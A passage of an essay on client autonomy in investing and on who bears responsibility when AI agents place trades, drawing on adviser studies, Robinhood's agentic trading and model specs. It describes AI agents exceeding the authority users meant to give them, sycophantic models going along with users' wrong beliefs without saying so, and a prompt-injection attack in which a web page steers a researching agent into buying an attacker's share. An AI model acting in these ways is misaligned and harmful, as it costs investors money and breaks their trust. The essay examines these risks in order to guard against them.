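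The concern for dependants and taxpayers also depends heavily on the amount. Losing $15,000 would be unpleasant for this client but would probably cost nobody else anything, whereas losing $300,000 might cost others money. If the aim is to protect other people, a limit should depend on the share of the client's savings at risk, but most existing limits depend on the product.

The freedom to take risks belongs to adults who can understand them, so orders from people with impaired judgment raise a different difficulty. FINRA's temporary holds don't fully address it, because a firm must suspect exploitation to use them, and a person in the early stages of dementia can order a ruinous trade without being exploited.

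An app also has fewer chances to notice that a customer is distressed or impaired. The brokers who took telephone orders from the divorced woman losing her settlement could hear that she was distraught. An app receives the name of a fund and an amount. It could look for unusual behavior, such as a customer placing the same large order three times in an hour, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of a firm's 10,000 older customers have a serious impairment. A program that correctly flags 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, would flag 90 impaired customers and 495 others. About 85 percent of the people flagged would be able to decide for themselves. That many errors might be acceptable if the firm telephoned the people flagged, but would be hard to justify if it refused their orders.

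### The advantage of saying nothing

Making clients bear the results of their own decisions is fair, and it gives them a reason to be careful.

Restraining only advice lets a firm avoid responsibility by keeping quiet. This gives the broker, who is best placed to warn the client, a reason not to do so. Suppose a broker sees the order for $300,000 and knows from the account form that this is 60 percent of the client's savings. If the broker asks, "Have you considered an ordinary index fund instead?", a reasonable client might take the question as a recommendation. The broker would then need to know enough about the client to justify it. If the broker says nothing and places the order, Reg BI does not apply.

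Defenders of the present distinction between advice and orders worry that if firms could be liable for staying silent, they might attach a warning to every order, and clients would learn to click past them all. They also worry that courts would face the problem of hindsight that troubled the judges in de Kwiatkowski's case.

Part of the problem comes from firms' caution rather than the law. A broker can already explain how the fund's daily reset works, because general information is not a recommendation. The risk of making a recommendation begins when the broker applies that information to the client and suggests something else. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating that a short factual warning about an order's size or risk does not count as a recommendation. Canada's rule on unsuitable instructions goes further by making the objection compulsory.

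### Would professionals correct a mistaken client?

Encouraging professionals to speak up would help only if they gave good advice. Researchers have tested whether they do by sending out mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and record what they hear.

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent shoppers to life insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, costs much more and pays the agent a larger commission. The researchers calculated that a term policy plus a savings account could provide over six times as much value as a whole life policy.

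In the main experiment, shoppers made 557 visits to 304 agents. They described one of two needs, assigned at random. Some said they were worried about dying early and wanted affordable cover for their families, which called for term insurance. Others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, so whole life insurance might have suited them. Shoppers also said they had heard that one of the two products might be good for them, and that product was separately assigned at random. Many therefore expressed a mistaken belief that the agent could have corrected.

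These are the percentages of visits in which the agent recommended any term insurance, when the shopper had heard about the product from a friend:

| | Had heard term was good | Had heard whole life was good |
|---|---|---|
| Needed affordable cover | 25% | 9% |
| Needed help with saving | 12% | 3% |

Across all the visits, the shopper's beliefs changed the advice about as much as the shopper's needs did. Commissions can't fully explain this. When a shopper needed help with saving, whole life insurance fitted the need better and paid agents more. But agents mentioned term insurance more often if the shopper had heard good things about it, perhaps because contradicting a customer can lose them the sale.

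Still, commissions seem to have mattered more than catering to shoppers. Even when shoppers needed term insurance and had heard it was good, agents recommended it only about a quarter of the time, often in addition to a whole life policy rather than in place of one. One agent said that "term insurance is not for women". When shoppers wanted affordable cover and had heard term was good, agents who recommended term proposed about 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 rupees a year, while those who recommended whole life proposed 522,000 rupees of cover for 28,000 a year.

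The Wharton professor David Babbel defended whole life insurance by arguing that Americans who buy cheaper term policies don't invest what they save (quoted in InvestmentNews, *New study says 'buy term, invest the difference' is bunk*, 2015). That is a fair point about people who struggle to save, but it doesn't excuse selling a savings product to someone who has asked for cheap cover.

Competition helped a little. Among shoppers who needed term insurance, agents recommended at least some to 9 percent of those who had heard from a friend that whole life was good, and to 19 percent of those who had heard it from a rival agent. An agent could win over the second group by pointing out the rival's mistake. Shoppers who seemed to know more about insurance also got somewhat better advice. In a separate set of 217 visits, agents recommended some term insurance to 27 percent of them and 18 percent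 of the others.

American advisers did not do much better. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent advisers mystery shoppers who had different portfolios and beliefs. Some wanted to chase past returns, which suited an adviser who earned more from active funds. Others held too much of their employer's stock, a mistake the adviser had a financial reason to correct. A third group already held low-fee, well-diversified index funds and needed no correction.

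Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reports that the study covered more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area by shoppers in their thirties and early fifties. On average, the advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes, and they seemed to exaggerate the ones that made expensive products easier to sell. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50 percent, even though some clients had arrived with a good portfolio. Advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers. That fits the evidence from annuities that stricter duties improve returns, but advisers weren't randomly assigned to a legal status, so other differences between the two groups might explain the better advice.

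Both studies took place before Reg BI, and the Indian agents each sold for a single insurer, so a US broker today might behave better. The shoppers were also new customers, and an adviser may find it easier to tell a client of ten years that they are wrong. But a broker holding a client's order faces much the same temptation as the Indian agents, since objecting may lose the trade and perhaps the client. Some advisers would also see nothing to object to, since a Canadian adviser who chases returns with their own savings is unlikely to warn the 68-year-old about a fund that has just gained 162 percent.

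### Refuse, inform or delay

The last three premises support leaving the final decision with the client, but they don't show that the firm must carry it out immediately, without asking any questions. People who accept most of the argument can therefore disagree about what should happen between the order and the trade.

Supporters of stricter gatekeeping want firms to refuse orders that a client cannot afford or does not understand. This would have protected the divorced woman, and it is the only one of the three approaches that works when a client ignores every warning. It also stops firms from profiting from orders they know will be ruinous.

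Good gatekeepers are hard to find. The mystery shoppers' experience suggests that many professionals would approve orders they ought to question. Others might refuse too many. In a review of research on biased advice, Cain (2015) concludes that advisers with no money at stake tend to be too cautious on other people's behalf. Liability would also tend to make firms too cautious, because a client can sue over a loss the firm allowed but will seldom sue over a gain it prevented. Fixed limits, such as Europe's caps on leverage, don't rely on anyone's judgment, but they treat experts and beginners alike.

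Others would give clients the facts and let them decide. Disclosure is cheap and respects the client's choice, and it may be enough for someone who reads it. But the evidence on disclosing conflicts of interest is discouraging. In July 2010 India began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one kind of policy, which invested customers' savings in stocks. Shoppers asked about these policies in 257 visits before and after the change. The share of agents recommending them fell from 83 to 56 percent, but the agents mostly switched to other whole life policies whose commissions they did not have to disclose. The share recommending term insurance stayed at about 1 percent. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules should cover all the products that can replace one another.

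Schoar adds that a German rule requiring advisers to explain how they are paid had no noticeable effect, because it is easy to overwhelm a customer with information. According to Cain, disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. But these findings concern what advisers reveal about their pay, so they offer little evidence on whether a plain warning that a fund can lose money while its index stays flat would change a client's order.

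A third approach slows or questions an order without forbidding it. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) defend what they call "asymmetric paternalism": rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and place little burden on people who are not. They offer this as a test that both supporters and opponents of regulation could use, and apply it to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law. *Camerer, et al. (2003) on Asymmetric Paternalism* (2015), an outline of the article, notes that whether people's choices serve their well-being is a question of fact that nobody should settle by assumption.

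The test can be put as simple arithmetic. If a share *p* of clients are mistaken, and a measure gains each of them *B* and costs everyone else *C*, it is worth having when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose a one-day delay leads mistaken clients to cancel, which is worth $2,000 to each of them, and costs every other client $50 in inconvenience. The delay is worthwhile if more than about 2.4 percent of clients are mistaken. A ban might also be worth $2,000 to each mistaken client, but if it cost every other client $1,000 by denying them an investment they wanted, it would be worthwhile only if more than a third of clients were mistaken. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why someone unsure how many clients are mistaken might accept a delay and reject a ban.

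The essay *Paternalism and Psychology* warns that mild measures of this kind are "neither innocuous nor obviously benign". Governments can misuse them, and they can act as a psychological tax on whatever they discourage. A client who feels foolish after reading a warning and buys the fund anyway is worse off than if the firm had said nothing. That harm seems small beside the possible loss on a $300,000 order.

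A day's delay would most hurt the investors who understand the technology fund best, because they tend to hold it for only a day or two. If the index rises 2 percent while a $300,000 order is waiting, the buyer misses a gain of about $18,000. Britain's 24-hour wait for some high-risk investments partly avoids this problem because it applies only when a client first buys from a firm. An American version could apply to a client's first purchase of a leveraged fund and to any purchase that put more than, say, a quarter of their declared savings into one. That threshold would have to count the client's whole holding, not just each order, or the 68-year-old could avoid the wait by placing ten orders of $30,000.

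## AI agents that place trades: whose decision is it?

Suppose the 68-year-old tells an AI agent to "grow my savings", and the agent buys $300,000 of the tripling technology fund. The client authorized the trade but didn't choose the fund, and nobody at the broker suggested it. The rules on advice and orders assume that an investment was either the professional's idea or the client's, but this purchase was arguably neither.

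### How agentic trading works

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform (Robinhood, 2026). The agents come from other companies and include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside software.

The customer adds Robinhood's link to the AI program, logs in to authorize the connection, and opens a separate "agentic" account with money for the agent to trade. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can place trades only in the agentic one, so it can't mistakenly spend money the customer keeps elsewhere. This protects the 68-year-old more if they move $15,000 into the account than if they move $300,000.

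Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that agents could use in June. One looks up a company's ticker symbol, another returns share prices, a third simulates an order and returns any warnings, and a fourth places the order. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford shares could use all four within seconds. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time.

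Customers can review each order before it goes through or let the agent trade without asking. But by November, some customers with an outside agent still didn't have the setting that enforces these reviews, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it covers. The product handled only shares at first and has since added options and cryptocurrency.

In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, for customers who don't want to connect one themselves. The customer names the agent and picks a model from a menu, and the agent asks the customer to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, even overnight. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers.

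Far fewer people have used agents so far. According to Finder, Robinhood's latest figures are about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. The trade total counts both purchases and sales, so the amount invested could be much smaller. Robinhood also said in September that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, about 200 times for each account open at the time. That figure covers any use of a tool, including checking a price, although Roberts describes these uses as transactions.

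### How much access brokers give

AI tools had less power at Robinhood before May. In February, for example, Robinhood's Cortex assistant could fill in an order for certain shares but left the customer to submit it. The products now available fall into roughly four levels:

| Access | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Analyze the customer's holdings | An outside agent looking at a customer's main Robinhood account |
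| Prepared orders | Fill in an order for the customer to submit | Robinhood's Cortex assistant |
| Approval required | Submit an order once the customer approves it | Robinhood's in-app agents, by default |
| Autonomous | Submit orders without asking | Robinhood's in-app agents with approvals off |

Webull, another broker, also accepts outside agents, according to Finder, and lets them trade futures and event contracts, which are bets on whether something will happen. SoFi offers a tool called Composer that automatically carries out a strategy the customer has already reviewed. Roberts lists the broker Public, along with eToro and Coinbase, among firms that let customers connect their own agents, while Finder reports that Public keeps its AI inside its own app. Public may do both.

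An agent's level of access doesn't show how much the customer has decided. Composer trades automatically, but a SoFi customer may know exactly which rule it will follow. A Robinhood customer might approve every order and not know why the agent picked those shares.

### What robo-advisers do differently

Software was managing people's savings long before AI agents began placing trades. A robo-adviser typically collects a new client's age, income, goals and risk tolerance, invests the money in a mix of funds, and rebalances it without the client approving each change. In the US, the firm that provides it is usually a registered investment adviser and owes the client a fiduciary duty.

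Robinhood also offers managed portfolios, called Robinhood Strategies, through an affiliate registered with the SEC as an adviser. If the 68-year-old gives that affiliate $300,000 and asks it to make the money grow, the affiliate must consider whether the client can bear a large loss. But if the client gives the same money and instruction to an AI agent, Robinhood treats every resulting decision as the client's own.

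A firm doesn't escape an adviser's duties just by automating its decisions. An AI agent could ask everything a robo-adviser asks, and it may already have more information about the client's holdings. But the accounts it reads won't necessarily show a pension, a dependent spouse or savings at another bank, and Robinhood does not guarantee the "suitability" of anything an agent produces.

### Robinhood's answer

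Robinhood tells customers who use an agent that "all investment decisions are yours". It classifies the agentic account as self-directed, like an account in which the customer places each trade personally. On this view, the agent's orders are unsolicited, so Reg BI doesn't apply to them.

The same page describes the product as a way to "automate investment decisions" and warns that an agent may trade without the customer's direct input. Both descriptions can be true as far as losses are concerned, because people who let someone else trade for them normally have to honor the trades. But a client with a discretionary account also bears the losses, and the adviser who chose the investments still owes that client a fiduciary duty. The duties on recommendations depend mostly on who chose the investment, not on who agreed to bear the loss.

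Robinhood's wording can't settle the matter either, because a disclaimer doesn't stop a recommendation from being one.

### Three instructions

One way to tell who chose an investment is to ask whether two competent people given the same instruction would place nearly the same trade. If they would, the client made the decision. If they could reasonably end up with very different portfolios, the person or program following the instruction made much of the decision.

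When a client tells an agent to "buy 10 shares of X," the client has chosen the company and the amount, and the agent decides at most when to trade and what type of order to use. The SEC lets a human broker choose the best moment in the day to fill an order without treating that as investment advice. The order is the client's own, even if it is foolish. If the agent mistakenly buys 100 shares at $150 each, the client has spent $15,000 instead of $1,500. The dispute is then about who pays for the error, and the error doesn't make the agent an adviser.

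**"Rebalance to 60/40"** usually means 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. If the client has $80,000 in one share fund and $20,000 in one bond fund, the agent needs to move $20,000 from shares to bonds, as almost anyone would.

Now suppose the client has $100,000 in the shares of ten companies and no bonds. The agent must decide which $40,000 of shares to sell, and whether to buy safe government bonds or risky corporate ones. It could also move the other $60,000 into the technology fund that triples daily returns, which would move like $180,000 of technology shares on the first day. The account would then be 60% shares and 40% bonds on paper, but far riskier than the client probably meant. Under the NASD's 2001 guidance, adding a list of securities to such a mix usually turns education into a recommendation, and an agent that chooses those securities has gone beyond what the client decided.

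A client who says "Grow my savings" has given the agent a goal and almost nothing else. One agent might buy a broad share fund, and another the technology fund, at far greater risk.

A human who did the agent's work would have these roles:

| Instruction | Left to the agent | If a human asked before trading | If a human traded without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10 shares of X | Timing and type of order | Takes an order | Takes an order |
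| Rebalance to 60/40 | Often which securities to trade | Recommends the securities they pick | Uses limited discretion, or more if the client set few limits |
| Grow my savings | Nearly everything | Recommends investments | Manages a discretionary account |

If the client must approve each trade, a human adviser recommends investments rather than managing the account, but a fund the adviser proposes is still not the client's idea. Approval also protects the client only if they think about each request. A client who receives 20 proposals a day may soon approve them all, and then the agent controls the account in practice.

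Whose decision a trade is depends more on how much the client left open than on the number of trades. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a named share whenever its price falls at least 2 percent in a day. If that happened 40 times in a year, the agent would spend $4,000 without further approval, but the client would have set the company, the amount of each purchase and the trigger. Another sample asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". This client has chosen a theme and left the agent to choose the companies and how much to invest in each.

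Whoever classifies an order has to read the whole conversation, because the final instruction alone can be misleading. Suppose the client says "grow my savings", the agent replies that the technology fund has gained 162 percent in a year, and the client answers, "Fine, buy $300,000 of it." The last message is as exact as an order for 10 shares, but it was the agent who brought up the fund.

That should be easier than it was with telephone orders, where the only evidence was often what the broker and client remembered. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. Complete records would also show who first mentioned the fund.

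### Who might owe the client a duty

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, consider it unsettled whether an autonomous system that recommends or places trades gives "investment advice" under the Advisers Act. If it does, the adviser could be the system's developer, the platform that deploys it, or a firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect that the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

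The broker's argument that it made no recommendation is strongest when the client brings an outside agent. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. If the client chose Claude and Claude chose the fund, the broker has a good case that it recommended neither. It still has duties that apply to any order, such as seeking the best available terms and deciding whether to approve the client for options trading.

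The argument is weaker for agents in the broker's own app. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is no different from acting on something a customer heard from a friend or found on the internet. But Robinhood chooses these agents, installs them in its app and connects them to its order system. The 2001 guidance also holds firms responsible for tools that pick securities to fit a client's goals and finances.

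Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, shows how the firm might defend itself. It attributes the agent's output to another company's language model and says that the output doesn't represent Robinhood's recommendations. But it also says that Robinhood supplies the agent's tools and interface, and that the agent remembers the user's holdings and past conversations to personalize what it does. If the customer version works the same way, Robinhood may have built the part that tailors suggestions to each client, and tailored suggestions are more likely to count as recommendations.

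If regulators attributed the in-app agent's choices to Robinhood, the firm would still owe its duty to customers who turned off approvals, because the trades would count as implicitly recommended. Customers wouldn't waive that duty by accepting the terms, either.

A model's developer might be an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising people about securities for compensation. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its customers pay for help with everything from recipes to tax forms. That argument would be weaker for a version designed to pick investments. A developer that doesn't know about a trade and can't see the client's account would have little chance to judge whether the investment suits the client, but an agent connected through MCP sends much of that information to the developer's systems.

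Robinhood can earn more when an agent trades more, because of payment for order flow. Customers will also pay for most models by the token, the unit of text a model processes, so longer research brings in more fees. A broker making recommendations would have to disclose and manage conflicts like these, though neither incentive proves that anyone has designed an agent to trade too much.

The user bears the losses, and the Husch Blackwell lawyers think Robinhood's terms suggest that users would also answer for any laws their agents break. One such law bans spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they go through. A user who typed "grow my savings" had no such intent, and it's unclear whether software can have intent under the law. With several companies and a user involved, each could blame the others.

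If neither the broker nor the developer owes the client a duty of care when an agent picks an investment, nobody does. That is acceptable when the client's instruction is "buy 10 shares of X", because nobody would have assessed that order on an ordinary trading app either. It is much harder to defend when the instruction is "grow my savings", because a human professional who provided that service would be an adviser.

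### Warnings that reach only the software

Many investor protections work by giving the client information before the trade. When an agent trades on its own, the client may never see that information. The tool that simulates a Robinhood order returns its warnings to the agent, which may not pass them on. The employee agreement stated that, with approvals off, testers might not see prices, disclosures or confirmations, "whether or not" the law required Robinhood to provide them.

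Europe's appropriateness test faces a similar difficulty, because it checks a representative's knowledge instead of the client's. A capable AI agent could probably explain the daily reset of a leveraged fund, so testing the agent would not show whether the client understood the risk. Testing the client would be more useful, but a client who has said only "grow my savings" may not know which products the questions will cover.

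An outsider could also take over the agent. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it will follow them. An agent researching small companies might find a page telling it to buy a share that the attacker wants to sell. *Philipp* left in place the British duty to question orders from an agent who seems suspicious, but that duty concerns dishonest people. A hijacked program isn't dishonest, and its order may look ordinary to the broker.

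### What officials have asked and advised

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agentic trading. Their letter, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), accepts that AI could help people invest better but warns that brokers' disclaimers leave legal responsibility unclear. It asks 13 questions:

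1. Had the SEC consulted brokers and AI companies about the launches?
2. Had it given any of them formal approval, exemptions or guidance?
3. What safeguards does it require or recommend?
4. What obligations and liability do AI developers have?
5. Has it called for specific limits, such as caps on funding or order size, approval of trades, or records of transactions?
6. Does using an outside agent reduce the broker's own obligations, including under Reg BI?
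7. When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
8. Must agents, or the people who provide them, act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts?
9. Has the SEC analyzed whether particular models can comply with securities law?
10. What rules govern developers' use of investors' personal data?
11. Could similar agents all trade the same way and destabilize markets?
12. Could agents act on invented, outdated or manipulated information?
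13. Does the SEC have enough power to deal with these risks, or must Congress act?

Questions 6 to 8 matter most to a client who makes an unwise request, because the answers would determine whether anyone has to consider the client's needs. The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by its abandoned proposal on predictive data analytics. They asked for written answers by 31 July. No reply appears to have become public by early December, though the SEC may have answered privately.

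The SEC still plans to focus on recommendations when it examines brokers. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, examiners will look at advice about account types and retirement rollovers, and at whether firms weigh costs and alternatives. If an agent's orders count as unsolicited, examiners would have little reason in those reviews to check whether the orders suited the client.

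FINRA has said more about AI agents, but mostly about those that firms use in their own work. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists risks the regulator sees, including agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them and general-purpose agents that lack the specialized knowledge a task requires. An agent that meets a "60/40" target by buying a triple-leveraged fund could do both. Ruppert adds that the list creates no new rules and that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

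FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests that firms give agents narrow access, log their activity, decide who can shut them down, and keep them away from trading, payment and account-modification systems. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, notes that the regulator worries about agents drifting beyond their intended task and compounding their own errors. This advice is in tension with a product designed to let customers' agents trade. A firm could answer that its own agents put every customer at risk, while a customer's agent can lose only what that customer has set aside. Still, the technical failures would be much the same, and a retail customer is less able than a brokerage to notice them.

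### The case for letting agents trade

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, describes agents as tools "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". The firm points to the separate account, the trade notifications and the option to approve each order. These are real safeguards, and a customer who tries an agent with a few hundred dollars risks little.

Agents might also correct some of the mistakes self-directed investors make. In another of Robinhood's examples, an agent checks whether a long-term investor holds too much in one company or industry, and then rebalances the portfolio. Few people with small accounts can pay a human to do that. If regulators required every broker to act as an adviser when it allowed agents, some brokers would probably stop allowing them, and customers might give agents their passwords instead.

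Human advisers have been less enthusiastic. In The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, one said the product seems built to make users feel they have researched an investment well. Advisers compete with these agents for clients, so they have a reason to find fault, but the concern fits Barber and Odean's evidence that heavy trading lowers returns. Access to a hedge fund's tools doesn't give customers the skill to use them well, and a tool that trades overnight makes it easier to trade too much.

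The members of Congress also had a wider worry that agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once. The $1.6 billion traded through Robinhood's agentic accounts is too small to move the whole market. But if many agents were told to find little-known companies and picked the same few, they could move those companies' share prices well before agentic trading became a large part of the market.

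A rule could take account of both sides by depending on what the client told the agent to do. Brokers could keep treating exact orders as the client's own, whichever program delivered them. When an agent in the broker's own app picks the investment, the broker would have to meet the standard that applies to its human staff. That standard would not apply to agents that clients bring from elsewhere, unless the SEC decided that the agents' developers were advisers. The rule would also give brokers a reason to prefer outside agents, much as the present rules give them a reason to say nothing about a client's order.

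## How an AI agent should handle an unwise instruction

Companies that build AI agents can't wait for regulators to decide who owes the user a duty. When a 68-year-old with $500,000 tells an agent to put $300,000 into the tripling technology fund, the agent's developer has already influenced how it will respond.

### How language models treat investors

Most of these agents run on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for imaginary users who were 15, 30 or 50 years old and wanted to take little, some or a lot of risk. The models put over 93 percent of the money for shares into US companies, compared with 59 percent for a global index fund, and they favored technology companies and heavily traded shares. They put more than half the money into individual shares or actively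 managed funds. When users told ChatGPT that they didn't want to pay management fees, it still put over 48 percent into these investments, though that figure includes individual shares, which carry no management fee and so fit the request.

Winder and colleagues trace these tendencies to the models' training data, which include a lot of English-language writing about large American companies. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested. None of the imaginary users asked for anything unwise, so the study is better evidence of what a model picks when told to "grow my savings" than of whether it would follow an unwise instruction.

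Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether a model could find out what a client wants. Sixty people each played investors described in short stories. A small model, Llama-3.1 8B, interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four shares, which the participants ranked. The model correctly identified 70 percent of the preferences, compared with 85 percent for a human expert and 50 percent for guessing. For the risk-taking investor, the model identified only 53 percent. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares or contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes made up preferences.

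When the interview gave the model a wrong profile of the investor, participants did worse than when it had no profile. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with an expert's, using a score that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Participants averaged 0.11 when the model knew nothing about the investor, 0.48 when it had captured most of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it hadn't.

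Participants also couldn't tell good advice from bad. They trusted the personalized adviser about as much as the one that knew nothing about them. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use a cheerful, extroverted version of the model than a cautious one, although their rankings were worse after talking to the cheerful one (0.12 against 0.26). That comparison included only 31 people, so the gap in rankings could be due to chance.

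More capable models still rely heavily on a client's self-reported risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients and then worked out which facts predicted the results. Risk tolerance generally accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four. Under suitability law, a client's ability to bear a loss matters as well as their willingness, and brokers in the SEC's cases lost when they relied on willingness alone.

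*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used a US survey that asked the same people about their willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009. About 41 percent gave a different answer the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to the models twice, changing only that answer. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, or $120,000 to $175,000 on savings of $500,000.

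An answer this changeable deserves less weight. Let *ρ* be the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *R*² the share of the variation in answers that age, income and other facts predict. The weight on the client's stated answer should then be

*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

With *ρ* = 0.47 and *R*² = 0.21, *λ* is about 0.33, so when a client's answer moves by one step, an adviser should move their estimate of the client's real attitude by only a third of a step. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this justifies. Their estimate assumes every change of answer is noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, and some people must really have changed their minds.

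Telling the models to discount the answer caused a different problem. After the researchers added a line saying that such answers were unreliable, the models recommended 22 percent stocks, up from 4 percent, to clients who had said they would take no risk. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, some clients had picked an answer by mistake, and one clarifying question cut the resulting change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still followed clients who said they had changed their minds deliberately, though real clients won't always answer as clearly as the scripted ones.

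The models took age into account. For clients who chose the highest risk rating, they recommended about 85 percent stocks to those under 40 and 55 percent to those aged 60 or over. The 68-year-old's order would expose them to technology shares worth 180 percent of their savings on the first day, so a current model would probably not suggest it. These recommendations may not show how a model would respond to a client who has already chosen a portfolio.

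AI models sometimes defer to users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about company finances that had known answers, and added invented details about the user's beliefs that pointed to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24 percent, and no model acknowledged the influence of those details in more than half of its answers. Most models lost less accuracy when the user simply told them they were wrong.

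These were questions of fact, and a client's taste for risk isn't an error that a model should resist. But a client who believes the fund will recover whenever its index does is making a factual mistake, and an agent that has stored that belief as part of the client's profile might go along with it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. Care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

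The passages of OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warn against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's models should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or more time to think, and raise these points where appropriate. They should not treat a prediction about what the user will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI should warn people who are being idiots but let them be idiots.

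The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude reaches a similar position. Under it, Claude should consider a person's immediate request, the goals behind it, any unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean toward respecting their choice. Anthropic relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI, which relies more on principles and rules. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this difference.

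Both companies ask more of their models than US law requires of a broker who receives an unsolicited order, since the broker may place the order without comment. Their approach is closer to the Canadian procedure, in which the firm objects and the client then decides. It also resembles Laby's account of a fiduciary as someone who adopts the client's goals and interprets instructions in light of them.

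The resemblance to fiduciary duty is weaker for loyalty. Under OpenAI's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model subject to both. If a broker builds an agent on GPT, the broker's instructions can take priority over the customer's, whereas an adviser with a fiduciary duty has to put the client first.

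These documents are mostly aspirations, and a client can't sue an adviser's employer for falling short of its own aspirations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. An order for $300,000 of a legal, popular and very risky fund is a difficult case.

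### Six possible responses

The financial rules suggest six ways to respond when a client gives an exact order that looks unwise:

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Place the order | The possible loss is small for this client, or the client has already considered it | None, unless the order was a mistake |
| State a concern once, then place it | The product has a risk that buyers often miss, or the order conflicts with a goal the client has stated | A few seconds of reading |
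| Ask for missing facts | The answer could change what the agent does next | Time and some privacy |
| Require recorded confirmation | A loss could change how the client lives, or the client seems to misunderstand the product | A few minutes, and a record that a company could use against them in a dispute |
| Delay | The client is making a first large purchase of a complex product, or seems rushed or pressured | The price may move before the trade |
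| Refuse | The order is illegal, or someone other than the client seems to be behind it | The client loses the trade or has to place it elsewhere |

An agent can combine these. It might ask a question, learn that the client is rich, and place the order without further comment.

A client who has turned off approvals may be asleep when the agent places a trade, and a warning in the activity log the next morning comes too late. If an order is serious enough to deserve a warning, the agent should wait for a reply before placing it, even if the client normally lets it trade without approval. The agent should also look at the client's whole position, because small purchases under a standing instruction can add up to a large holding.

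The agent should be open about whichever response it chooses. It would be wrong to buy $100,000 of the fund instead of $300,000, or to stall in the hope that the client forgets.

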